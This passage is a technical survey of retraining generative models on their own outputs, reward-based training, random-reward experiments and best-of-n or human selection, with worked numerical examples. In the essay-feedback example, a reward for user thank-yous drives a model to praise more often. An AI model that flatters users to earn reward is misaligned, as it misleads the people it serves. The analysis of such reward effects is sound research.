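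When every later batch is purely synthetic, a developer does better to ignore those batches and keep the estimate from the first round. That estimate has a variance of 1, compared with 1.64 under equal weighting. Amin and colleagues prove that giving the first round extra weight is also better than equal weighting when the later batches contain a little human data.

### From counting tokens to training models

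*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on Their Own Data* (Bertrand et al., 2023) gives conditions under which a neural network's parameters return to the best fit on human data after a small disturbance. According to Fu and colleagues, the paper's first result assumes unlimited samples and a first model with almost no approximation error. A second result allows finite samples but simply assumes limits on the statistical and optimisation errors.

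*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) restates the remaining conditions. The average log-probability of human text must peak at the best fit, falling off in every direction nearby. The shape of that peak must change only a little when the training data changes a little. The share of model-generated data must also be small enough.

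The token example shows a simple version of this result. With unlimited samples, each round adds no sampling error and multiplies the old error by 1 − s, so any fresh share shrinks the error toward zero. In a network with many parameters, model text can push some parameters further from the best fit than the human text pulls them back, which is why the result limits the synthetic share. The result also requires a good first fit, so that the hill keeps its shape when model text replaces some of the human text. Large networks usually have many parameter settings that produce the same outputs, so their hill has flat ridges, and the condition fails as stated.

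Fu and colleagues bound the total variation distance between later models and the human distribution without assuming limits on the statistical errors. If every round after the first uses only synthetic data, keeping their bound small requires sample sizes that grow faster than the square of the number of rounds. For a single token, growth slightly faster than linear is enough. The difference is probably because their bound adds total variation errors, which shrink at best as one over the square root of the sample size, whereas the token calculation adds squared errors, which shrink as one over the sample size. Their analysis assumes smooth distributions over continuous data such as images, so it doesn't directly cover text.

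Bakshi and Chakraborty have a result with much weaker assumptions, though it covers only a single round of training with unlimited data. Suppose a developer trains on a mix of human text and text from the old model, and chooses the new model with the lowest average logarithmic loss. No model can have a lower average loss than the old model on the old model's own text, because the old model gives that text exactly the right probabilities. So if the new model does at least as well as the old one on the whole mix, and the mix includes any positive share of fresh human data, the new model's average loss on human text can be no higher than the old one's.

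This argument doesn't need realisability. But because the loss on human text measures the KL divergence from people to the model, a round of retraining can lower that loss and still make the model more likely to do things that people never do.

### Models that favour the most common answer

So far the model has sampled its outputs at the probabilities it learned. Many systems instead give their most probable answer, or something close to it, and retraining on those outputs consistently shifts frequencies toward the most probable answers. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that gives the most probable label calls all of them nurses. If users post these labels online and the next model trains on them, the proportion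 labelled as nurses in the data keeps rising. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses leaves the proportion unchanged.

Taori and Hashimoto bound how far such a bias can grow. They choose a statistic, such as the fraction of women labelled as nurses or the toxicity of a text completion. In each round, people add m labelled examples and the latest model adds k, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far. Their main assumption is consistent calibration. Whatever labels a dataset contains, a model trained on it must on average reproduce the dataset's value of the statistic to within an error δ. The bias in the model's answers then never exceeds

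(m + k)/m × δ

The formula above follows from assuming that the bias in the dataset has stopped growing at some level b. The model's answers can then have a bias of at most b + δ. New human examples have no bias, so the new data's bias is at most k/(m + k) × (b + δ). Setting this equal to b gives b = (k/m)δ, and the model's own bias is δ more than that. The model's bias can therefore reach twice the calibration error if people supply half of the new examples, and ten times the error if they supply a tenth.

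For example, suppose a model sharpens the frequencies it learns by squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one. If two thirds of its training labels are nurses, 80 percent of its answers are nurses. Across all possible proportions, the largest gap between the share in the training labels and the share in the answers is about 15 percentage points, so δ = 0.15. If half of the new labels come from people, the dataset settles at about 81 percent nurses and the model's answers at about 95 percent. That is 28 points above the human rate of two thirds, within the bound of 30 points.

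A small δ limits bias only on average, because the definition averages over datasets and training runs. The token-counting model from earlier has δ = 0, since its expected frequency always equals the frequency in its data. The bound therefore limits its average bias to zero, but rare tokens still vanish from individual runs. Calibration keeps the loop from drifting consistently in one direction, while large samples and fresh data control random drift. Taori and Hashimoto set random drift aside in their proof by assuming that the developer draws a whole new dataset each round.

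The bound also holds only if the distribution of queries stays the same. This assumption is reasonable for photo labels, since a labelling model probably doesn't change which photos people take. It is less safe for text, because a model's output becomes context for later text, and users may change what they ask once they have a model to ask. Suppose a model is miscalibrated by 50 percentage points in contexts that make up 1 percent of queries, and is perfectly calibrated elsewhere. Its average error is half a percentage point. If the loop raises the share of these contexts to 40 percent, the average error rises to 20 points, even though the model's behaviour in each context hasn't changed.

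In Taori and Hashimoto's language experiments, toxicity and repetition grew over the rounds of retraining. They grew much less when the model sampled its text than when it used beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences.

### When the learner can't recognise its own text

In all of these loops, the developer trains on human and model text in the same way, without knowing which is which. In the token example with a 10 percent human share, after ten rounds of mixed data the developer has received twice as much human text as in the first round. If the developer could identify the human text, an estimate from it alone would have half the variance of the first-round estimate. Without that knowledge, when each round's data replaces the last, the variance is nearly five times that of the first round.

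An imperfect detector may not help. Suppose it keeps 90 percent of the human text but also lets through 20 percent of the model text. By a formula from Bakshi and Chakraborty, the human share rises from 10 percent to a third. If the developer gathers enough extra text to refill the training set, the steady variance falls from 5.3 to 1.8 times that of one round. Otherwise, the training set shrinks to 27 percent of its original size and the variance rises to about 6.7 times that of one round. This happens because the discarded model text still held information from earlier human samples, and losing it outweighs the benefit of a higher human share.

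Amin and colleagues show that ordinary training can get stuck permanently when nobody labels the data by source. In the tasks they consider, each query has two possible answers, only one of which is correct. People always give the correct answer, and the learner can represent the correct rule. The learner picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on all the data so far, a method called empirical risk minimisation. On purely human data, this method eventually learns the correct rule.

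Suppose one query makes up a thousandth of all queries, and each round has 1,000 examples. The query is missing from the first round with probability 0.37, and the learner may then guess the wrong answer. If the model supplies 90 percent of later labels, the query then appears with the wrong answer 90 percent of the time. The learner follows the majority, so it recovers only if the correct labels catch up. The number of wrong labels minus the number of correct ones is a random walk that goes up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1. With probability 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the walk's first step is up and it never returns to zero, so the learner repeats the mistake forever, even though people keep supplying correct answers. If the model supplies less than half of the labels, the correct ones eventually catch up.

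For these numbers, the theorem's lower limit on the long-run error rate is about 1 in 10,000. That is a small loss of overall accuracy, but all of the error falls on a rare query, where a wrong answer may matter most.

As with the growing share of nurses, this failure occurs because the learner always produces the majority answer in its data. A model that instead matched the frequencies in its latest data would give the wrong answer 100 percent of the time at first, then 90 percent, then 81 percent, and so on towards zero.

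Amin and colleagues offer two replacements for the standard method. In the first, the developer occasionally deploys a model that answers at random, and later trains only on labels collected during those periods. If the model supplies 90 percent of those labels, 55 percent of the total are correct (all of the human ones and half of the random ones), which is enough for the learner to find the rule. Users would sometimes get a useless model, and halving the error takes about 16 times as much data.

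The second replacement relies on the developer still having the previous model. Any label that differs from that model's answer must have come from a person, so it reliably identifies a mistake by the model. A label that matches could have come from the model itself, so it doesn't show whether the answer is right. An existing method for learning from positive and unlabelled examples then finds where the model is wrong. The developer has to know what share of the labels came from the model, and halving the error takes about four times as much data.

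Neither method is easy to apply to open-ended text. People give many different answers to the same question, and a language model that samples its output could have written almost any of them, so a disagreement no longer shows that a human wrote the answer. Both proofs also don't account for how much computation the methods need.

### A game with replayed outputs

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a generator that receives its own outputs mixed in with real examples. The paper treats a language as an infinite set of valid strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known collection and reveals valid strings one at a time. After each one, the generator outputs a string, and it succeeds if all its outputs from some point on are valid and new. With replay, the adversary may also show the generator's own earlier outputs to it, including invalid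 ones.

Whether replay makes the task harder depends on what counts as success. In uniform generation, the generator must succeed after a set number of distinct examples, which is the same for every language in the collection. Non-uniform generation lets that number depend on the language. Generation in the limit requires only that the generator eventually succeeds, provided the adversary's schedule reveals every valid string. In proper generation, the generator must name a language from the collection that contains only valid strings, and the adversary can replay any string from a language the generator has named. Racca and colleagues determine in which of these settings a guarantee that holds without replay still holds with it.

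| Type of success | Finite collection | Countable collection | Any collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Still holds | Still holds | Still holds |
| Non-uniform | Still holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| In the limit | Still holds | Still holds | Can fail |
| Proper, in the limit | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

In the uniform case, the number of distinct examples the generator needs is known in advance. The generator repeats the first example it received until it has that many. Its outputs up to then are all valid, so replaying them does no harm.

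The generator can't use this trick without a number fixed in advance. One language in the proof consists of all the positive whole numbers, and d is the number of examples that should be enough for it. Another contains only the numbers from 1 to d, zero and all the negative numbers. The adversary shows 1 to d. The generator must now produce new positive numbers, and the adversary replays each of them. But the same sequence is also possible if the second language is the true one, since the numbers above d could all be replayed mistakes. After enough examples, the generator has to produce new numbers that are in both languages, but the only such numbers are 1 to d, which it has already seen.

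Racca and colleagues give an algorithm for generation in the limit that works for any countable collection of languages, including any list of languages that computer programs can recognise. The generator records everything it outputs and discards any example that matches an earlier output. It also avoids outputting some strings that would distinguish between the languages still possible. If one of those strings later appears as an example, it must be genuine, so the generator can rule out the languages that lack it.

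Proper generation can fail with only four languages. Two contain zero and all the negative numbers, plus either 1 or 2. The other two contain zero and all the positive numbers, plus either −1 or −2. The adversary first shows 0. If the generator names one of the first two languages, the adversary can show −1 and −2 as replays, then all the positive numbers. The true language could then be either of the last two, but each contains a negative number that the other lacks, so the generator can't safely name either.

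These results concern whether a string is valid, not how often people would write it, so a generator can succeed while producing only a narrow and unusual part of the language. The impossible cases also depend on an adversary that picks the worst order of examples, which ordinary data collection doesn't do. On the other hand, the successful algorithms rely on recognising exact copies of earlier outputs, but text on the web may be paraphrased or partly edited by people.

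### Loops among several models

Models also train on one another's text. Wei and colleagues describe this as a network in which each model trains on its own human data and a weighted mix of text from itself and the others. Each model's amplification factor measures how much a small disturbance in its synthetic training data changes its parameters after retraining. The factor grows with the share of synthetic data and falls when human data tightly constrains the parameters. If disturbances shrink overall as they travel around the network, the group returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance.

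For example, suppose two models each train on their own human data and the other's text. One multiplies disturbances by 1.5 and the other by 0.5. A disturbance that goes around the loop returns at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original size, so the pair is stable even though one model amplifies errors. If the second factor were 0.8, the product would be 1.2 and the guarantee would no longer apply. One such loop removes the guarantee for the whole network, however well the other models behave. The theorem covers only small disturbances near an existing resting point, and it uses the same hill-shaped likelihood condition as the result of Bertrand and colleagues.

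A stable group need not stay close to the people each model learned from. Suppose 60 percent of the people behind the first model's data would give a certain answer, and 30 percent of those behind the second model's. Each model trains on equal parts of its own human data and the other model's text, and matches its training mix exactly. The frequencies a and b with which they give the answer then settle where

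a = (0.60 + b)/2 and b = (0.30 + a)/2

which gives a = 0.50 and b = 0.40. The gap of 30 points between the two groups of people has become a gap of 10 points between the models. Neither model has collapsed, and both receive fresh human data in every round, but each has moved 10 points away from its own population. A bound on distance from "people" in such a network therefore has to specify which people. Wei and colleagues prove a general version for symmetric networks, in which better-connected groups of models have a lower limit on how much their outputs can differ.

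Wei and colleagues tested the theory with four image generators on a standard set of small photographs. Image quality fell in every network as the synthetic share rose. When the models started from different kinds of photographs, their outputs generally became more alike with more synthetic data and denser connections between models. The exception was models that trained only on their own outputs, and Wei and colleagues attribute the differences between those models to instability.

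## When does a reward leave the model's answers unchanged?

The retraining loops above gave every output the same weight. Developers more often score outputs with a reward and train the model towards higher scores, which usually changes its answers. The answers might stay the same if the reward depends only on the query, but "depends only on the query" has two meanings.

Under the strict condition, every answer to a given query earns the same reward, so r(x, y) = r(x) for query x and answer y. For example, a developer might give one point for any answer to a medical question and nothing for any answer to a riddle. Training with this query-only reward leaves the model's answers unchanged, at least on average. Under the weaker condition, the reward can also depend on the answer, but not on anything earlier or later, and the model's answers don't affect which queries come next. Training can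 change the answers under this query-and-answer reward with independent queries, but its effects are much easier to analyse.

### Three consequences of a query-only reward

The simplest way to train on rewards is the policy gradient. The model samples an answer, and the training program changes the parameters in the direction that makes this answer more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward. With π(y|x) for the model's probability of answer y, and ∇ for the rates at which a quantity changes with each parameter, the average update on query x is

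Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇ ln π(y|x)

If the reward is the same for every answer, it can move outside the sum. Since ∇ ln π equals ∇π/π, the rest simplifies:

r(x) Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = r(x) ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = r(x) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change of parameters can alter their sum, and the average update is zero.

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, and its only parameter is the logarithm of the odds of A against B. If both answers earn a reward of 1, sampling A raises the parameter by 0.3 and sampling B lowers it by 0.7. The model samples A more often, but each A changes the parameter less, so the average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. If B earns only 0.5, the average change is 0.21 − 0.105 = 0.105, and A becomes more likely.

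The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this proof for a different purpose. To reduce noise, developers often subtract a baseline from the reward. The baseline is a number that depends on the situation but not on the action taken, and the proof shows that subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. A query-only reward is mathematically a baseline with no other reward attached. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) notes that the proof fails if the baseline depends on the action, because the baseline can then no longer be moved outside the sum.

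Some training methods penalise a model for moving away from a reference model. For each query x, they maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model to the reference, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If every answer to x earns the same reward r(x), the average reward is r(x) whichever answers the model gives, and only the penalty can change the objective. The penalty is zero when the model matches the reference and positive otherwise, so the optimum is the reference model.

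*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on human preferences without a separate reward model, gives the optimum for any reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward depends only on the query, the exponential is the same for every answer and cancels against Z(x). The paper calls two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the query, and proves that equivalent rewards have the same optimum. A reward that depends only on the query is therefore equivalent to a reward of zero.

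The last consequence concerns filtering. Suppose a developer keeps each sampled answer to query x with probability k(x) and trains the model to imitate the answers that remain. Answer y then makes up this share of the kept answers to x:

π(y|x) k(x) / Σ_y′ π(y′|x) k(x) = π(y|x)

The filter changes the mix of queries but not the distribution of answers to each one. If half of the queries are about medicine and half about mathematics, and the developer keeps a tenth of the medical answers and all of the mathematical ones, the new training set is 91 percent mathematics. The medical answers keep their relative frequencies, but there are fewer of them, so the random drift that also occurs in unfiltered retraining is larger.

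A filter that drops whole queries can still change the mix of answers if it chooses which queries to drop by looking at the answers used for training. Suppose the developer samples two answers to each query and drops the query if they agree, because it seems too easy or too hard. Every remaining pair contains one A and one B, so A's share falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The developer can avoid this by judging difficulty from one batch of answers and training on a new batch.

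### Why such a reward can't improve answers

In the two-answer example, a filter that weights A and B equally leaves A at 0.7. If A gets weight 1 and B gets weight 0.5, A's new share is

0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7 / 0.85 ≈ 0.82

The exponential in the formula for the optimum acts as the same kind of weight. Rewards of 1 for A and 0.5 for B give the same result when β is about 0.72. When β is 0.1, A's weight is about 148 times B's, and A's share rises to 0.997.

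The formula also shows that no other kind of reward leaves the optimum at the reference. The two match only if exp(r(x, y)/β) equals Z(x) for every answer y the reference model can give to query x, so all of those answers must earn the same reward. To improve a model's answers, a developer has to reward some answers to a query more than others, which moves the optimum. The developer can still use reward terms that depend only on the query to decide which queries the model practises on, or to make training less noisy.

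A reward that meets the strict condition can preserve human-like behaviour the model already has, but it doesn't bring the model any closer to people. If a base model gives a harmful answer twice as often as people do, it will still do so after training with a query-only reward. In an extreme example from Joshi and colleagues, every answer to every question earns full marks, so a learner needs no demonstrations to get a perfect score. But they prove that if there are infinitely many possible questions, each with more than one possible answer, no number of demonstrations can guarantee that the learner matches the demonstrator's habits.

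### An average of zero can still move a model

The gradient result is an average over all the answers a model might give, but each training step uses only a few. In the two-answer example, suppose both answers get a reward of 1 and the developer takes one step of size 1 from a single sample. A's probability becomes 0.76 if the model gave A, and 0.54 if it gave B. On average the parameter doesn't change, but A's probability falls to 0.69, because equal changes in the parameter don't produce equal changes in probability.

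Larger rewards make the update noisier. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) derives a formula for the update's variance that includes the square of the baseline. If both answers earned 10 instead of 1, the update would still average zero, but its variance would be 100 times as large.

Developers can remove this noise by comparing answers to the same query. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, samples a group of answers to each query and scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If the reward depends only on the query, every answer in the group gets the same reward, so the reward produces no update.

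If the reward is random, such as a coin flip that gives each answer 1 or 0, two answers to the same query can earn different rewards, so GRPO does update the model. But no answer has a higher average reward than any other, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that each answer's average GRPO score is zero.

Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, instead found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Accuracy can't rise that much unless the answers change, so an average score of zero didn't keep the Qwen model's answers the same. The effect depends heavily on the model. They report that rewards of this kind often fail to help Llama 3 or OLMo 2, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards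 did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once that probability has grown by a set fraction. If the fraction is 20 percent, a token with probability 0.50 can gain 0.10 before the rule applies, while a token with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. This may favour whatever the model already tends to write. The zero-average proof doesn't cover clipping, because a clipped update is not just the reward times a gradient.

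Chen and colleagues calculate that this bias is too small to act as a useful learning signal. They propose that more accurate models gain because they produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, also describes a third explanation, that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems when shown 60 percent of each problem's text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on a newer test, AIME 2025. The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

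In Chen and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, clipping reduced the variety of the model's answers and made the model more deterministic. A simplified theory that ignores clipping predicts that random rewards leave this variety unchanged. For keeping a model close to human behaviour, the loss of variety may matter more than the accuracy gains, because the model can lose rare human answers even if its test score stays the same.

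*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answers and rewards alone determine the outcome of training. The researchers took two saved versions of the model OLMo-2-1124-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, and trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards. When both trained on answers written by the earlier version, the later one gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 0.6. The later version started at 13.5 percent accuracy on arithmetic problems, and one of its runs ended at 80 percent. In a separate experiment on twelve later versions, where each model generated its own answers, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. The researchers prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, but their experiments show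 that training on such rewards can still change a model's answers substantially.

### Queries that share parameters

A language model shares parameters across queries, so training on one query can change its answers to another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyses a model with separate parameters for each query, so training on one query has no effect on the others.

Sharing does no harm to the average if the reward is query-only for every query, because a sum of zeros is still zero. Trouble starts when the reward is query-only for some queries and not for others. Suppose a model can't distinguish between two equally common queries and answers both with A at 0.7 and B at 0.3. The developer keeps every answer to one query. For the other, the developer keeps every A but only half of the Bs. The next model learns from the combined data, where A's share is

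(0.7 + 0.7) / (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.15) = 1.4 / 1.85 ≈ 0.76

A has therefore gained six points on the query where both answers earned the same reward. Real models can distinguish most queries, so this spillover is usually partial, but rewarding short answers in mathematics could plausibly also shorten replies to people asking for advice.

Mao and colleagues found that training with random rewards on one set of prompts can change a model's answers to others. They replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy on real arithmetic problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent across 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The instruction apparently triggered the same behaviour with random tokens as with real problems.

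### Independent queries and one-step problems

The standard name for the weaker reading is the contextual bandit. A learner sees a context, chooses an action and receives a reward, and its choice does not affect the next context. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) states that reinforcement learning reduces to a contextual bandit under this condition.

The independence applies only to queries, because each token changes the context for the next. But that change is completely predictable, since the program adds the new token to the end, so Joshi and colleagues treat the whole answer as one action. *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the penalised problem then has an exact formula for its optimum, the one given earlier. If a developer instead treats each token or reasoning step as a separate action and rewards it, the problem generally has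 more than one step.

When queries are independent, an error on one doesn't cause errors on later ones. A model that gets 1 query in 1,000 wrong makes one error on average over 1,000 queries. In the worst case from imitation learning, where one mistake ruins every later step, the same error rate leads to an average of 368 errors over 1,000 steps. Independence also lets the developer work out the best behaviour for each query separately.

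Joshi and colleagues' guarantee for learning from correct answers requires the queries to be independent draws from one distribution. It holds even if the demonstrator chooses each correct answer after seeing all the earlier ones.

Training can move a model's answers towards reward even when the queries are independent of its earlier answers. In the example with weights of 1 and 0.5, A rises from 0.70 to 0.82 however the developer draws the queries. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes penalised training as updating the original model on the reward, much as one updates a belief on evidence. On this view, a reward that depends only on the query is evidence that fits every answer equally well, so it leaves the answers unchanged. If the reward also depends on the answer, it fits some answers better than others, and the model shifts towards those.

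### A conversation in which the first answer matters

In a conversation, later queries usually depend on earlier answers. Suppose a user asks a model whether an essay is any good, and the model criticises it with probability 0.7 and praises it with probability 0.3. The user then sends either a thank-you or a complaint. The probability of a thank-you is 0.4 after criticism and 0.9 after praise. The developer gives no reward for the model's first answer, and one point for its second if the user's message was a thank-you, whatever that second answer says.

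The model can raise its average reward by praising more, even though the reward at each turn depends only on the current query and so seems to meet the strict condition. If p is the probability of praise, the average reward is 0.4(1 − p) + 0.9p = 0.4 + 0.5p. With β at about 0.72, as before, the optimal probability of praise is 46 percent. A developer who instead trained only on the conversations with a thank-you would get 49 percent (0.27 / 0.55).

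Writing out the average reward shows where the proof breaks. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two queries, y₁ and y₂ the answers, and P(x₂|x₁, y₁) the probability that the user sends x₂ after the first answer:

Σ_y₁ π(y₁|x₁) Σ_x₂ P(x₂|x₁, y₁) r(x₂) Σ_y₂ π(y₂|x₂)

The last sum equals 1, so the reward's average update to the second answer is still zero. For the first answer, the proof fails because r(x₂) can't move outside the sum over y₁ when the probability of each second query depends on y₁. If the user's next message didn't depend on the model's answer, r(x₂) could move outside the sum and the average update would again be zero. A query-only reward therefore preserves behaviour over several turns only if the answers don't affect later queries, or if the reward depends only on the opening query, which no answer can change.

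The one-step analysis of query-and-answer rewards fails here too. Suppose the developer also rewards candour in the first turn, giving 1 point for criticism and 0.5 for praise. With β at 0.72, this reward alone would raise criticism from 70 to 82 percent. But the second-turn reward for pleasing the user adds an average of 0.4 after criticism and 0.9 after praise. Both totals are then 1.4, so the optimum stays at 70 percent.

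A developer can restore the zero average by crediting each answer only with the reward from its own turn, so that the first answer gets no credit for a later thank-you. But the model then can't learn from the reward about the longer-term effects of what it writes, and a developer training a tutor or a software agent may need it to.

Another solution keeps the later rewards but makes them cancel. *2D-DPO* (2024) treats two rewards as equivalent over several steps if they differ by Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is any function of the state. Over a conversation, these differences add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ is the same at the end of every conversation, the answers can't affect the total. In the essay example, the developer would give one point when the thank-you arrives and take it back when the conversation ends, so praise and criticism would again earn the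 same.

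## What does selecting the better outputs do to the distance from people?

How far selection moves a model from where it started depends largely on the selection rule. A filter with the same pass mark in every round may move the model only once, while a rule that always prefers the higher-ranked answer keeps moving it.

Two idealised selectors show the difference. Both calculations assume exact refitting, meaning that each new model gives every answer exactly as often as it appears among the selected outputs. They measure distance from the base model, so they leave out the base model's own errors. If the base model gives an answer twice as often as people do and selection makes that answer four times as likely, the new model gives it eight times as often as people do.

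### A filter with a fixed pass mark

Suppose a program accepts or rejects each answer to a query, always in the same way, and the base model's answers pass with probability a. The developer discards the failures and refits the model. Every rejected answer now has probability zero, and every accepted answer y has probability

π₁(y|x) = π₀(y|x) / a

With a pass rate of 0.25, each accepted answer becomes four times as likely. In the second round the model produces only answers that pass, so the filter removes nothing and further rounds don't change the model. The KL divergence from the new model to the base model stays at ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. The accepted answers also keep their relative frequencies.

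The factor of 4 holds for a single query with a pass rate of 0.25. In an average over many queries, some can have much larger factors. On a hard query with a pass rate of 0.001, an accepted answer becomes 1,000 times as likely, even if it reaches the right result by a faulty argument.

The filter also has to be consistent. Suppose a judge passes one style of answer 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent. Each round multiplies the odds of the first style against the second by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and 20 rounds multiply them by about 10.5. The pass mark must stay fixed too. A developer who keeps the best quarter of each round's outputs raises the mark every time, and can make a top answer four times as likely in every round. (Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of a fixed policy's options, take this step only once.)

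### The best of several samples

In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n answers to a query, ranks them by a reward and keeps the top one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the resulting probabilities for a reward without ties. Let F(y) be the probability that a random answer from the base model ranks no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it ranks strictly lower. The base model's probability of y is then F(y) − F⁻(y). The winner ranks no higher than y only if all n samples do, which happens with probability F(y)ⁿ. Therefore

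probability that y wins = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ = (F − F⁻) × [Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²F⁻ + … + (F⁻)ⁿ⁻¹]

The square bracket contains n terms, none larger than 1, so best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely. A rare answer near the top of the ranking comes close to that limit.

If F is the probability that a random answer from the base model ranks no higher than y, then refitting on the best of n answers changes that probability to Fⁿ. Each further round raises it to the nth power again, so G rounds of best-of-n are the same as drawing nᴳ answers from the base model and keeping the best. With n = 4, ten rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 1,048,576 answers.

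| Rounds | Fixed filter, pass rate 0.25: largest factor | Best-of-4: largest factor | Best-of-4: limit on KL (nats) | Best-of-4: top-ranked answer that starts at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 4 in a million |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 1.8 | 16 in a million |
| 5 | 4 | 1,024 | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 4 | 1,048,576 | 12.9 | 65% |

If a mistake ranks first because of a flaw in the reward, it becomes the model's usual reply, even if the base model makes it only once in a million queries. Ordinary answers disappear even faster. The total probability of the lower half of the ranking falls to 6 percent after one round and about 1 in 65,000 after two.

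The KL column uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, suppose that every answer is very rare, and let u be an answer's rank, the share of the base model's answers that fall below it. Under the base model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n, its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average, under best-of-n, of the logarithm of that density, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/n.

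Researchers had often treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper limit, and that the true figure can be much smaller when some answers are common. With two equally likely answers, selection can at most give the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n is. For the divergence in the other direction, from the base model to the selected one, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper limit of n − 1 − ln n. That is 1.6 nats for one round of best-of-4 and over a million for ten rounds, because the base model's usual answers have become extremely rare.

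### When people choose among outputs

Image services such as Midjourney show a user four pictures for each request, and the user enlarges a favourite. At least one public dataset consists of these favourites. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers repeatedly train a model on such choices. In the paper's model of the choice, a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so better outputs are more likely to be picked but not certain to be.

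If the developer trains only on chosen outputs, the model converges to producing only the base model's highest-reward outputs, in their original relative frequencies. The proof assumes a fixed reward whose maximum the base model already reaches with positive probability. When K is very large, t rounds have the same effect as maximising the reward with a KL penalty of weight β = 1/t, even though the developer never computes a reward. Ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1, which in the earlier two-answer example raised the probability of answer A from 0.70 to 0.997.

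Ferbach and colleagues also limit the KL divergence when each round includes data from a fixed reference distribution, which can be human data. A short argument gives the same limit for the largest probability ratio. Let c be the share of chosen outputs in the training set, and let M be the most by which any output's probability exceeds its probability in the reference data. One choice among K multiplies a probability by less than K, so

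next M ≤ (1 − c) + cKM

If cK is less than 1, M never exceeds (1 − c)/(1 − cK), however many rounds the loop runs. With K = 4, no output can become more than 1.5 times as common as in the reference data when the chosen share c is 10 percent, or more than 4 times as common when c is 20 percent.

At a share of 25 percent this limit disappears. If half of each training set is human and the rest comes from strict best-of-4, a top-ranked answer that people give once in a million times rises to about 40 percent after 20 rounds and settles at about 46 percent. Selection greatly increases the amount of human data needed, since in unfiltered retraining even a 10 percent human share kept the typical error small for common tokens.

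Below the threshold, the limit holds for any reward, including a bad one, but the model can still drift in a bad direction within that limit. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes experiments in which attackers altered users' choices for 20 percent of the compared pairs. Adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the image generator.

Users' tastes may also change as they see more model output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that preferences move towards the features of what the model produces. If the model trains only on chosen outputs, the loop can then settle on any single item, and an item with a large enough early advantage takes over completely. The outcome depends on where the loop started, so it may not reflect what people wanted before they saw the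 model's output.

In their experiments on ten kinds of photographs, when simulated users first preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes in the generator's output rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When the users first preferred cats, the output shifted towards cats. Fixed preferences should produce the same shifts, so these runs don't isolate the effect of changing tastes. When real photographs made up 90 percent of each training set, the proportions of the ten kinds stayed nearly even, whichever kind the users first preferred.

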